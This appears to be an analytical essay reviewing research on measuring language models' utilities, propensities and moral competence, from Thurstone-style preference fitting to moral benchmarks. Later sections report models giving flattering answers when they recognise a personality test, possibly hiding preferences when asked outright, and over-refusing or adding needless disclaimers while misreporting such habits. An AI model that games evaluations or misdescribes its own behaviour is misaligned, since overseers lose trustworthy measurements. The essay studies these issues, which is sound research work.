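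Testing these conditions can provide some of the evidence that Michell asks for. Like double cancellation in conjoint measurement, they concern only the order of a person's preferences, and people can violate them. The economist Maurice Allais described an example in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is set to 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no set of utilities fits both choices.

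### When the answers vary

A language model may give different answers when a researcher repeats a question. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model for inconsistent judgments in 1927. It assumes that the utility of each option fluctuates around an average, μ, with a spread, s, and that the chooser picks whichever option is higher at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, then:

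P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(sx² + sy²))

The function Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the chooser picks the better option 76% of the time. If the averages differ by 2, the figure is 92%. So a model that picks A over B and B over C 76% of the time each should pick A over C 92% of the time, and a researcher can check whether it does. If both spreads are 2 and the averages differ by 1, the chooser picks the better option only 64% of the time.

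Like the Rasch model, Thurstone's model infers distances from inconsistency, so Michell's paradox applies here as well. If a chooser is perfectly consistent, its choices reveal the order of its preferences but not the distances between them. With few repetitions, even an inconsistent chooser can look consistent. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked a model to compare 10,296 pairs of scenarios, ten times each. An option that a model prefers 92% of the time will win all ten comparisons in 43% of cases, making it look the same as one that the model always prefers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also simplifies the formula by setting every spread to 1, which assumes that a model is equally unsettled about every option.

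### Utilities for 500 outcomes

The best-known attempt to measure a language model's utilities is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the earth, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the options, and fitted Thurstone's model to the results.

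They found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a common multiple-choice exam for language models, had more coherent preferences. These models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their remaining choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Orderly choices between outcomes that are certain would show little more than how a model ranks them. But Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. This is better evidence that the distances between utilities are meaningful, because the researchers estimated the utilities from inconsistencies in the models' choices and then used the lotteries to test them against choices involving risk. The same trend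 appeared when models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

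Mazeika and his colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their evidence shows that capable models choose in an orderly way, but it doesn't show whose values the choices express. They also told a Llama model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A model can evidently produce sensible utilities for people it is only imitating, so the utilities it gives without such an instruction could also be those of a character, the helpful assistant.

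### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The paper's most widely quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers obtained it by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

If two countries have the same slope, a, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. A rate of ten to one requires a utility difference of 2.30 if the slope is 1, but only 0.23 if the slope is 0.1. If the spreads are both 1, a difference of 0.23 means that the model chooses the favoured country 56% of the time when the numbers are equal. An alarming exchange rate can therefore come from either of two different faults, a strong preference for one nationality or a slight preference in a model whose utility rises little with the number of people saved.

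Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries had the same score.

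This shows that the ranking of countries doesn't hold after a reasonable change to the question. GPT-4o may still value some lives more than others and answer "No preference" because developers train models to give approved answers on such subjects. Mazeika and his colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright. Khan and her colleagues also used a different measure, averaging ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. A better test would keep the neutral answer but offer a choice between saving ten American lives and one Japanese life, since a model that values lives equally should save the ten.

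Other changes of format shifted the models' answers too. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. In another test, the models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles, and their ratings changed when they had to explain their reasoning first.

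Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this kind of problem and found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated highly across seven languages, different labels for the options, and prompts with typing errors. The two findings are compatible, because all of these prompts still forced a choice and because high correlations are easier to get when the outcomes differ enormously. Rewording a prompt is unlikely to make a model rank an asteroid impact above a kayak. But two countries may be close enough for rewording to reverse their order, so the utilities are better evidence about large gaps than about small ones.

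### What disappears when researchers average both orders

Many models favour a letter, which is a form of response bias. Researchers therefore present each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a researcher offers three models a choice between outcomes x and y, and records how often each model picks x:

| | x is option A | x is option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
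| Picks "A" 80% of the time, whatever it says | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Picks "A" automatically 60% of the time, otherwise x | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The first two models have the same average, and Thurstone's model gives x and y equal utilities for both, which is reasonable because neither favours x over y. But the average hides the fact that the second model's answers depend on the letter, which a developer would want to know. The third model picks x whenever it isn't picking automatically, yet its average suggests only a mild preference. Averaging stops a bias towards one letter from changing which option a model appears to prefer, but the bias still makes the preference look weaker than it is.

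Mazeika and his colleagues argue that a model expresses indifference by picking the same letter even when the two options swap places. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They also found that utilities fitted the choices better after averaging over the two orders, but this is weak evidence because averaging should improve the fit whatever caused the bias. The car example is more convincing because the letter decided the answer only when the options were fairly close in value.

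A model that picks "A" whichever order the options appear in may not be indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between a car and $3,000, and prefers more money to less, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it still picks "A" in both orders at $3,500 and at $5,000, it has no settled preference over that whole range, so its preferences are incomplete. Averaging the two orders would record a tie at every sum in the range, but no utility function can represent those ties if the model prefers more money to less. Researchers could test for this by raising the sum in small steps.

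### One ranking or several?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that some inconsistency comes from a model having several rankings. Suppose a model answers as if it held three different rankings, each a third of the time: honesty above kindness above loyalty, kindness above loyalty above honesty, and loyalty above honesty above kindness. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle in which the model favours honesty over kindness, kindness over loyalty and loyalty over honesty, each two-thirds of the time.

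The researchers had seven open models compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. They tested whether each model's choices fit a single ranking with the same kind of noise for every option. If so, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. A statistical model with several rankings also predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking.

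Mazeika and colleagues let the spread differ between options, so a single ranking can break the rule, although Chawla and colleagues present this as a problem for their approach. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a spread of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.1. The chooser picks B over C almost always, but A over C only 75% of the time. True cycles are harder to explain, because in Thurstone's model the option with the higher average is always the more likely choice. GPT-OSS-20B produced a cycle in the traffic dilemma. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

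Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. Accounting for OLMo 3 7B's answers took the equivalent of almost five rankings for city populations and only 2.4 for the traffic dilemma. City populations are matters of fact, so the extra rankings presumably don't reflect different values. The model may just be guessing in different ways. For Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, one ranking was enough for the dilemma, but the jokes took about three. For a model like OLMo, a single utility is an average over its answers, and a user who asks once may get an answer that the average doesn't predict.

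### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

We expect people's values to affect their effort as well as their choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models for this effect. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about countries, religions, animals and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each pair of entries had one written for an outcome the model ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low.

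Other models judged the entries without knowing which was which. They preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since they preferred the entry whose prompt had urged the model to do well 76.8% of the time. The models did, however, do worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful than when there was no sponsor.

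Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice test are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. They have good evidence for this in the case of effort. But a conscientious translator would do her best even for a client whose cause she ranked low, and nobody would infer that she had no values. The models may also not have believed that the sponsor was real. A preference could still matter when the task involves choosing, such as recommending a charity. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and others in which models' donation advice matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed. A developer can therefore use utilities to decide which recommendations to check, but not to predict when a model will do careless work.

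### Tendencies that a model can have too much of

A utility scale ranks outcomes, but a developer may care more about a general tendency, such as caution, and an AI system can have too much or too little of it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of such propensities. In item response theory, the chance of success rises steadily with ability, but in this model it is high only if the propensity lies inside a band. This resembles Aristotle's account of virtue as a mean between two vices.

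The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose a system is biased towards red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias leads to the wrong choice. If a system picks the blue pot when it holds $200 but not when it holds $101, we can tell roughly how strong its bias is.

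For a propensity θ and a band from low to high, the formula is:

P(success) = A × σ(k(θ − low)) × σ(k(high − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The first σ falls towards 0 as θ drops below the band, and the second does so as θ rises above it. The number k sets how sharp the edges are. It equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, where a is the basic slope and r is half the band's width, so narrower bands have sharper edges. The factor A equals 1 / σ(kr)², which makes success certain at the middle of the band. For a band from −1 to 1 with a = 1, the chance of success is 100% at θ = 0, about 57% at θ = 1 and about 7% at θ = 2.

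Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism" (pronouncing on things one doesn't know about). They described seven levels of each, from −3 to +3, and had GPT-4.1 use the descriptions to assign a band to each question. They then instructed the models to show more or less of each propensity. The measured propensities usually correlated with the instructions at 0.9 or more, although the correlation for GPT-4o's introversion was 0.60. This is a useful check that the test detects deliberate changes, but, as with personality questionnaires, it doesn't show that a model's score without instructions describes how it ordinarily behaves.

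The researchers also asked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a program to forecast this from 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires, then added ratings of the propensities it requires. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised accuracy by 0.019 when the program had not seen any questions from the benchmark in training. The improvement appeared in 10 of 12 models and is unlikely to be random variation (p = 0.0068). When the program had already seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be random variation.

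A gain of 0.019 means the program orders about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. That is modest, but the benchmarks were not designed to test propensities. The added information came from ratings of the questions, not from measurements of the models' propensities, so the result is more direct evidence that questions make demands on propensities than that any particular model's score is accurate.

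*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026 by an overlapping team, extends the method to 28 propensities, including altruism, narcissism, need for power and ten basic human values. GPT-4o wrote the battery's 8,376 questions. In one example situation, a system can either finish a job in an hour on a shared computer or work alone for five hours and miss the deadline. Choosing to work alone shows at least a mild bias against cooperating.

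GPT-5.1 then assigned a band to each question without seeing the band GPT-4o had intended. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both ends of the bands were within one level of each other for 83.2%. Exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy. Romero and colleagues say this comparison checks only the consistency of the materials, since both models worked from the same descriptions and nobody knows the correct bands. They haven't yet used the battery to measure any system.

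Treating these levels as a scale of a model's values raises two difficulties. First, every question states a goal and has one answer that serves it, so a capable model can score as unbiased by following that goal, whatever it does when no goal is stated. Second, the levels are verbal descriptions. A system at level 2 gives way only when the stakes are extreme, and one at level 3 hardly gives way at all, but nobody has shown that this step is the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, asks AI researchers to state what type of scale their numbers belong to, partly because engineers' methods for calculating risk require it. For now, the levels can show that one model is more cautious than another on similar questions, but not that it is twice as far from neutral.

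### Counting values in real conversations

Choices between invented outcomes may never come up in ordinary use. A developer with access to real conversations could instead have a second model label the values that appear in each reply, such as honesty or respect for a user's independence, and count them, which requires no theory of utility.

Counts of how often a model appeals to a value, like counts of false statements, depend on what users ask for. A model has little reason to mention honesty while fixing a spreadsheet, so its appeals to honesty could double between March and June because more people had started asking how to break bad news. To find out whether the model had changed, the developer would have to give the March and June versions the same requests. She would also have to read some of the replies herself, because a reply can praise honesty and still mislead the user.

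## Can tests show that a model acts well for the right reasons?

An honest, considerate reply does not show why a model gave it. In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues call the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs "moral performance", and define "moral competence" as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report on their paper, compares performance without competence to a student copying a correct exam answer from his neighbour.

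The student will fail when he sits alone, and Haas and her colleagues think competence matters partly because it helps predict what a model will do in future. Competence in their sense falls short of virtue, which also involves feeling. A model could respond to the fact that someone would suffer and still not mind.

One obstacle to testing for moral competence is the "facsimile problem". A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, because its training text contains the well-known dilemmas along with people's answers. One remedy is to use unfamiliar cases. In one proposed case, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This superficially resembles incest, but the moral considerations are different, and a model that condemns it as incest may just be reacting to words associated with a taboo.

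"Moral multidimensionality" means that a moral judgment depends on many considerations, whose importance changes with the context. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, gives an example in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026). Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model has to take the surprise party into account and disregard the day of the week.

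### One refusal, two reasons

Suppose a hotel manager asks two models to answer a guest's email. The pool is closed for repairs, and the manager writes, "Lie to her and say it's open." Both models refuse. Model A refuses because the guest would be deceived about something she is paying for. Model B refuses because the request contains the word "lie". Three variations of the case would produce these results:

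| Variation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The manager writes "Tell her the pool is open" | Refuses | Agrees |
| The manager writes "Lie to her about dinner", because her husband has planned a surprise party | Agrees | Refuses |
| The guest arrives on Tuesday instead of Monday | Refuses | Refuses |

We can tell the models apart by rewording the request to remove the word "lie" while keeping the deception, or by using the surprise party, which keeps the word but makes the deception harmless. Changing the day does not tell them apart.

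A model that refuses only when the guest might complain would give the same three answers as Model A. To rule this out, the manager could ask each model to tell a former guest that nobody found her scarf, when an employee has kept it and she will never know. Some other explanation will always remain, as with the mouse and its cheese.

Researchers also have to vary things that shouldn't matter. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that subtle changes to the labels in dilemmas about driverless cars can alter which moral preferences a model appears to have.

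### Noticing what matters

The hotel manager's request makes the moral problem obvious. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find moral problems themselves. They divided moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognising what further information would help.

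In the first experiment, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 stories from existing research. The researchers then asked 590 other people to compare pairs of answers on each skill. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any skill, and four did better at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage on that skill, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human answer.

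The second experiment used 12 new stories, with less morally loaded language and the relevant facts mixed in with irrelevant details. 586 people compared the answers, and three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result was equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any skill.

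The reversal suggests that models are helped by having a dilemma already set out for them. However, the researchers compared the best of several human answers to each story with only the first answer from each model. The scores also depend on the assessors' preferences. On average, about 73% of assessors agreed on which answer was better. With roughly nine to twelve assessors per comparison, random choices would produce majorities averaging a little over 60%, so the agreement is real but modest. The philosophers' result could mean that philosophers notice no more than other people, or that they notice more and other people don't recognise it.

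Assessors may also react to an answer's style. In *A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind study, people agreed less with moral justifications that they believed came from AI, whatever the true source. A justification's length and typing errors influenced both their guesses about its source and whether they agreed with it. Kilov and his colleagues suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the models' answers, to make the styles more alike. Developers have since replaced all six models, so finding out whether current ones have the same weakness would require a new test.

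### Two ways to use a philosopher's rubric

MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on experts instead of public preference. Professional philosophers wrote marking rubrics for its 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each of the 500 published cases has 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly and avoids harmful advice. Another language model marks each answer against these criteria. Leading models scored only about 60–75%.

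Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to list what a good analysis should cover, while the models had to write an analysis, which may reasonably leave things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. They measured how much of each philosopher's rubric the model's rubric covered:

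| Model | Coverage by its rubric | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the others, covered more of the philosophers' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its ordinary answers scored 18 points lower. Small models may know almost as much about moral considerations as large ones but apply it badly. Or the rubric task may be too easy, because a criterion such as "considers everyone affected" suits almost any dilemma. Researchers could check this by comparing a model's rubric for one dilemma with a philosopher's rubric for another. If the coverage stayed high, much of the 86% would come from generic criteria.

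Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers', a ratio of 2.26. GPT-5.4 helped make these counts, and its own rubrics had by far the highest ratio, 4.44, though an item counted only if a separate comparison of the wording confirmed it. A longer list does not show better judgment, and Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning is more than listing as many considerations as possible.

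They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting these rubrics raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. The original rubrics may have penalised reasonable answers, but general criteria are also easier to meet, so the rise alone does not show that the new scores are more accurate.

The reanalysis makes it likely that the original scores understated what models can recognise when asked directly, but it provides less evidence about what guides their answers. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model can mention a consideration without using it. For example, a model could list the guest's interest in an honest answer, then recommend telling her the pool is open. They also warn that MoReBench's adjustment for length can reward short answers that meet the criteria without showing how the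 model reached its conclusion.

### Testing for a consistent policy

Researchers can test some requirements of competence without deciding which answer is right. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models control of a decision in three simulated jobs. In one, a customer asks what data a financial service collects. The model's instructions discourage it from answering directly and tell it to link to the privacy policy, although a direct answer is permitted. Libert and colleagues consider both choices defensible, and measure whether a model meets four conditions:

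- Stability: rewording the situation does not change how often the model answers directly.
- Monotonicity: as the data become more sensitive, from an email address to medical records, the rate of direct answers may rise, fall or stay the same, but it does not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the model makes the same choice nearly every time in the same situation.
- Pareto viability: if new facts make one option better for everyone involved and the relevant authorities permit it, the model chooses that option.

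Each job had five wordings and five levels of the factor that changed, making 25 versions. The researchers ran each version 100 times as a dilemma. They also ran it 20 times with added facts that favoured one option and 20 times with facts that favoured the other, for a total of 3,500 trials per model per job. For decisiveness, let p be how often the model takes the action at each level:

D = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

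If p is always 0.5, D is 0. If p is always 0.9, D is 0.64, and if the model always makes the same choice, D is 1. Pareto viability is P = 2c − 1, where c is the share of clear cases in which the model chose the better option. The overall score combines these with stability (S) and monotonicity (M):

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4), with a negative P counted as 0

None of the nine models met all four conditions in all three jobs. Rewording changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking an action by up to 99 percentage points, and it changed the rate by more than 50 points at least once for eight of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when it had to decide whether to intervene in a chemical leak, but 0.21 in the financial job. The models did better on monotonicity, scoring at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job.

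A high overall score can hide a serious failure. In the financial job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently answered customers directly, sometimes even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Practical wisdom should prevent this sort of mistake, because a commitment to openness doesn't justify giving someone information that is probably wrong. The model's P was 0.43, so it chose the better option in about 72% of the clear cases. But its other three scores were close to perfect, which gave it an overall score of 0.81.

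Meeting all four conditions wouldn't prove competence either. A model could meet them by always obeying whoever had authority, with no regard for the people affected. Several models scored almost 1 on the chemical leak because they consistently deferred to an engineer and handled the clear cases correctly. Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a minimum that a model has to meet before anyone asks whether its policy is good.

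They also suggest that agents built on language models are not currently the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to. Three scripted jobs are too few to support this. The dilemmas were designed to have two defensible answers, and wording may matter most when a model has little reason to prefer either one. The study also didn't include a human comparison, so we don't know how much rewording would affect people doing the same jobs. The failures in clear cases are stronger evidence of a moral defect, because in those cases the model had a good reason to choose one option.

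### Virtue profiles from ranked dilemmas

VirtueMap is meant to describe which virtues a model's preferences express. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave nine families of models seven everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a colleague's spreadsheet error after management has praised the report. The models ranked five possible responses from most to least ethically preferable. The researchers compared each ranking with separate orderings for practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. They kept an ordering only if more than 100 people had evaluated it and at least 95% had agreed with it.

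The scoring gives a response 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on, in both the model's ranking and the ordering for a virtue. It then multiplies each response's two numbers and adds the products. Identical rankings total 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 55 and opposite rankings total 35, and the researchers convert these totals to scores of 100 and 0. If a model swaps the top two responses but agrees about the rest, the total is 20 + 20 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 54, which converts to a score of 95.

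Across 44 complete runs, the average score was 90.4 for practical wisdom, 78.0 for courage and 76.9 for temperance. The rankings were fairly stable, with an average consistency of 90.3%. Claude scored highest on truthfulness and courage, and GPT scored highest on temperance.

In these profiles, each model gives one ranking per dilemma, which cannot perfectly match two different orderings. The scoring can therefore make courage and temperance appear to conflict. Claude, MiniMax and Llama had the three highest scores for courage and the three lowest for temperance, and the two scores had a correlation of about −0.78 across the nine families. Aristotle thought that someone with practical wisdom would have the other virtues too, but a respondent who perfectly matched the ordering for wisdom would lose points for courage wherever the two orderings differed.

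Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos say that the profiles describe patterns of response under a particular procedure and do not show that models have virtues. They also acknowledge that people may have agreed too readily with the orderings because they saw them before giving their own. Even with better orderings, the questionnaire would show only which responses a model prefers in a written case, so a model could rank immediate disclosure first and still hide its own spreadsheet error from a user.

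### Whose standard does a benchmark use?

A benchmark that marks moral answers needs a standard, and researchers have mostly used human judgments. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations focused mainly on whether models match people's judgments about carefully chosen scenarios. But those judgments can be wrong. Kilov and colleagues compare this approach to testing mathematics by asking a system to predict what people will answer. The system could score well by reproducing people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

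Kierans and colleagues distinguish predicting how a population will judge a case from deriving a judgment from a moral theory. A model can do either without the other. They criticise researchers who test moral reasoning with questionnaires about what people care about. Someone who cares about harm may be a utilitarian, who adds up the harm to everyone, or a Kantian, who refuses to use one person merely as a means even to prevent greater harm. A high score for caring about harm does not show which principle a model would apply, or whether the model would apply that principle correctly.

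Developers also set standards for their own models. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's judgments enter these standards through its choice of principles, labels and thresholds. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics. If a model refuses to tell a white lie most people would approve of, it follows the constitution but loses marks on a benchmark based on public opinion.

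Philosophy Bench gives models 100 everyday dilemmas and has Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the responses by majority vote, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. All three judges come from companies whose models are being tested. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a duty-based principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused. A reader who thinks duties have no exceptions will consider Opus 4.7 the better model, but one who judges acts by their results would first want to know what happened to the people involved.

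Haas and her colleagues see this moral pluralism as a third obstacle and suggest that evaluations of competence may have to differ between cultures. Researchers could then use a benchmark to show that a model reasons well by a particular standard, without claiming that the standard is correct.

Benchmarks in other areas also often fail to measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks. They found recurring problems in how the benchmarks defined what they measured, chose tasks and scored answers. Ethics benchmarks have a further problem, because researchers who agree on the definition, task and scoring method can still disagree about which answer is right.

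### Do written reasons reveal the real ones?

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can influence the answer, because a model produces each new fragment from the text so far. But it may also have no effect, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should take more measurements and then took none.

Moral language is a poor guide to whether a model has moral reasons. In Philosophy Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes of any model family (an error rate of 12.8%) but largely avoided moral language in their reasoning. They may have answered correctly for non-moral reasons, or they may have responded to moral considerations without naming them, as a nurse may be unable to put her judgment into words. Conversely, a model can write about fairness because people in its training text do so when they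 discuss such cases.

Snoswell and his colleagues found that studies of models' justifications usually check the justifications for consistency or ask people to rate them. According to Kierans and colleagues, these studies do not test whether the reasoning supports the final decision. Even if they did, a sound argument might have played no part in producing the answer.

Researchers can learn more by using a model's written reason to predict what it will do in other cases. Suppose a model refuses the hotel manager's request and writes that the guest would be misled about something she is paying for. If that is its reason, it should still refuse when the manager rewords the request without the word "lie", and it should help with the surprise party. If it agrees to the reworded request, the reason it gave was at best incomplete. Researchers could also delete the sentence about the guest and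 let the model continue from the edited reasoning. A changed answer would be evidence that the sentence mattered, but an unchanged one would be harder to interpret, because the rest of the reasoning might have been enough to produce it.

Researchers could repeat this over many cases and count how often they correctly predict what the model does next from its written reasons. For comparison, they would also need to make predictions from its original verdicts alone. If 90% of predictions were correct with the written reasons and 60% with the verdicts alone, the reasons would contain useful information about the model's behaviour beyond what the verdicts provide. The variations would have to be new to the model, because otherwise it could have learned both the expected answers and the expected reasons.

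## What happens when people or models react to being measured?

A model that has learned which answers and reasons its testers expect can pass a test without having the trait they are testing for. This is one form of reactivity, a change that measurement causes in the person or system being measured.

Suppose a school starts counting how much lost property each pupil hands in. Carl hands in a pen because he sees a teacher watching, but keeps the next one he finds. He behaves differently only during the test. Ana reads in her school report that she is unusually honest and tries to live up to it. She has really changed, so her old score is out of date. Then the headteacher offers a prize for every item, and Ben starts handing in his own pens, so his score no longer has much to do with his honesty. A hidden camera would expose Carl, but it wouldn't make Ana's old score accurate again or stop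 Ben.

Krause (2018), in *Possible Effects of Social Science Measuring and Measurements on Persons*, argues that physical measurement is a poor model for psychology because people, unlike planks, can know they are being measured and can have a preference about the result.

### Looking good on a questionnaire

In a study by Anglim and others, job applicants gave more flattering answers than people with no job at stake. Krause points out that some people want a flattering score while others want an accurate one, so an average over both groups has little practical use.

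Hiring can make this worse. Suppose an employer considers only applicants who score above 8 on an honesty questionnaire. Of 100 applicants, 20 deserve such a score and another 20 get one by exaggerating. The exaggerators are a fifth of the applicants but half of those the employer considers. Exaggeration would only add noise to a test of diligence, but on a test of honesty it favours people who lack the trait.

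Language models also tend to give answers that make them look good. Psychologists call this a response bias too, but it depends on what the item says, whereas a habit of picking answers for their position or label does not. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new chat for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its average score for conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 out of 5, and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the scores moved in the socially desirable direction by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.

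GPT-4 also gave more flattering answers to a single item when the researchers told it that the item came from a personality survey, and the effect was about as large as that of showing it five items. That supports their explanation that the models recognised the test, rather than just making their answers consistent across the 20 items they saw at once. Wording every item in reverse roughly halved the shift towards flattering answers, so a tendency to agree can't account for all of it.

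Those models are now several generations old. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented characters, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression. On ordinary rating scales, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the flattering direction. The shifts were about as large as those in people told to fake their answers.

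Okada and his colleagues then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs and asked the models which statement in each pair was more accurate. The statements in a pair described different traits but were almost equally flattering, so a model could not look good by agreeing with every flattering statement. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the characters' intended personalities somewhat less well, though this may be partly because 30 comparisons give less information than 60 ratings. The same format also reduces faking when psychologists use it with job applicants.

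The experiment shows that models can fake answers on request, but it doesn't measure how much they do so unprompted. Answers that aren't faked can still be wrong. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote questions about model behaviours such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers were reliable, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

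### When a classification changes what it describes

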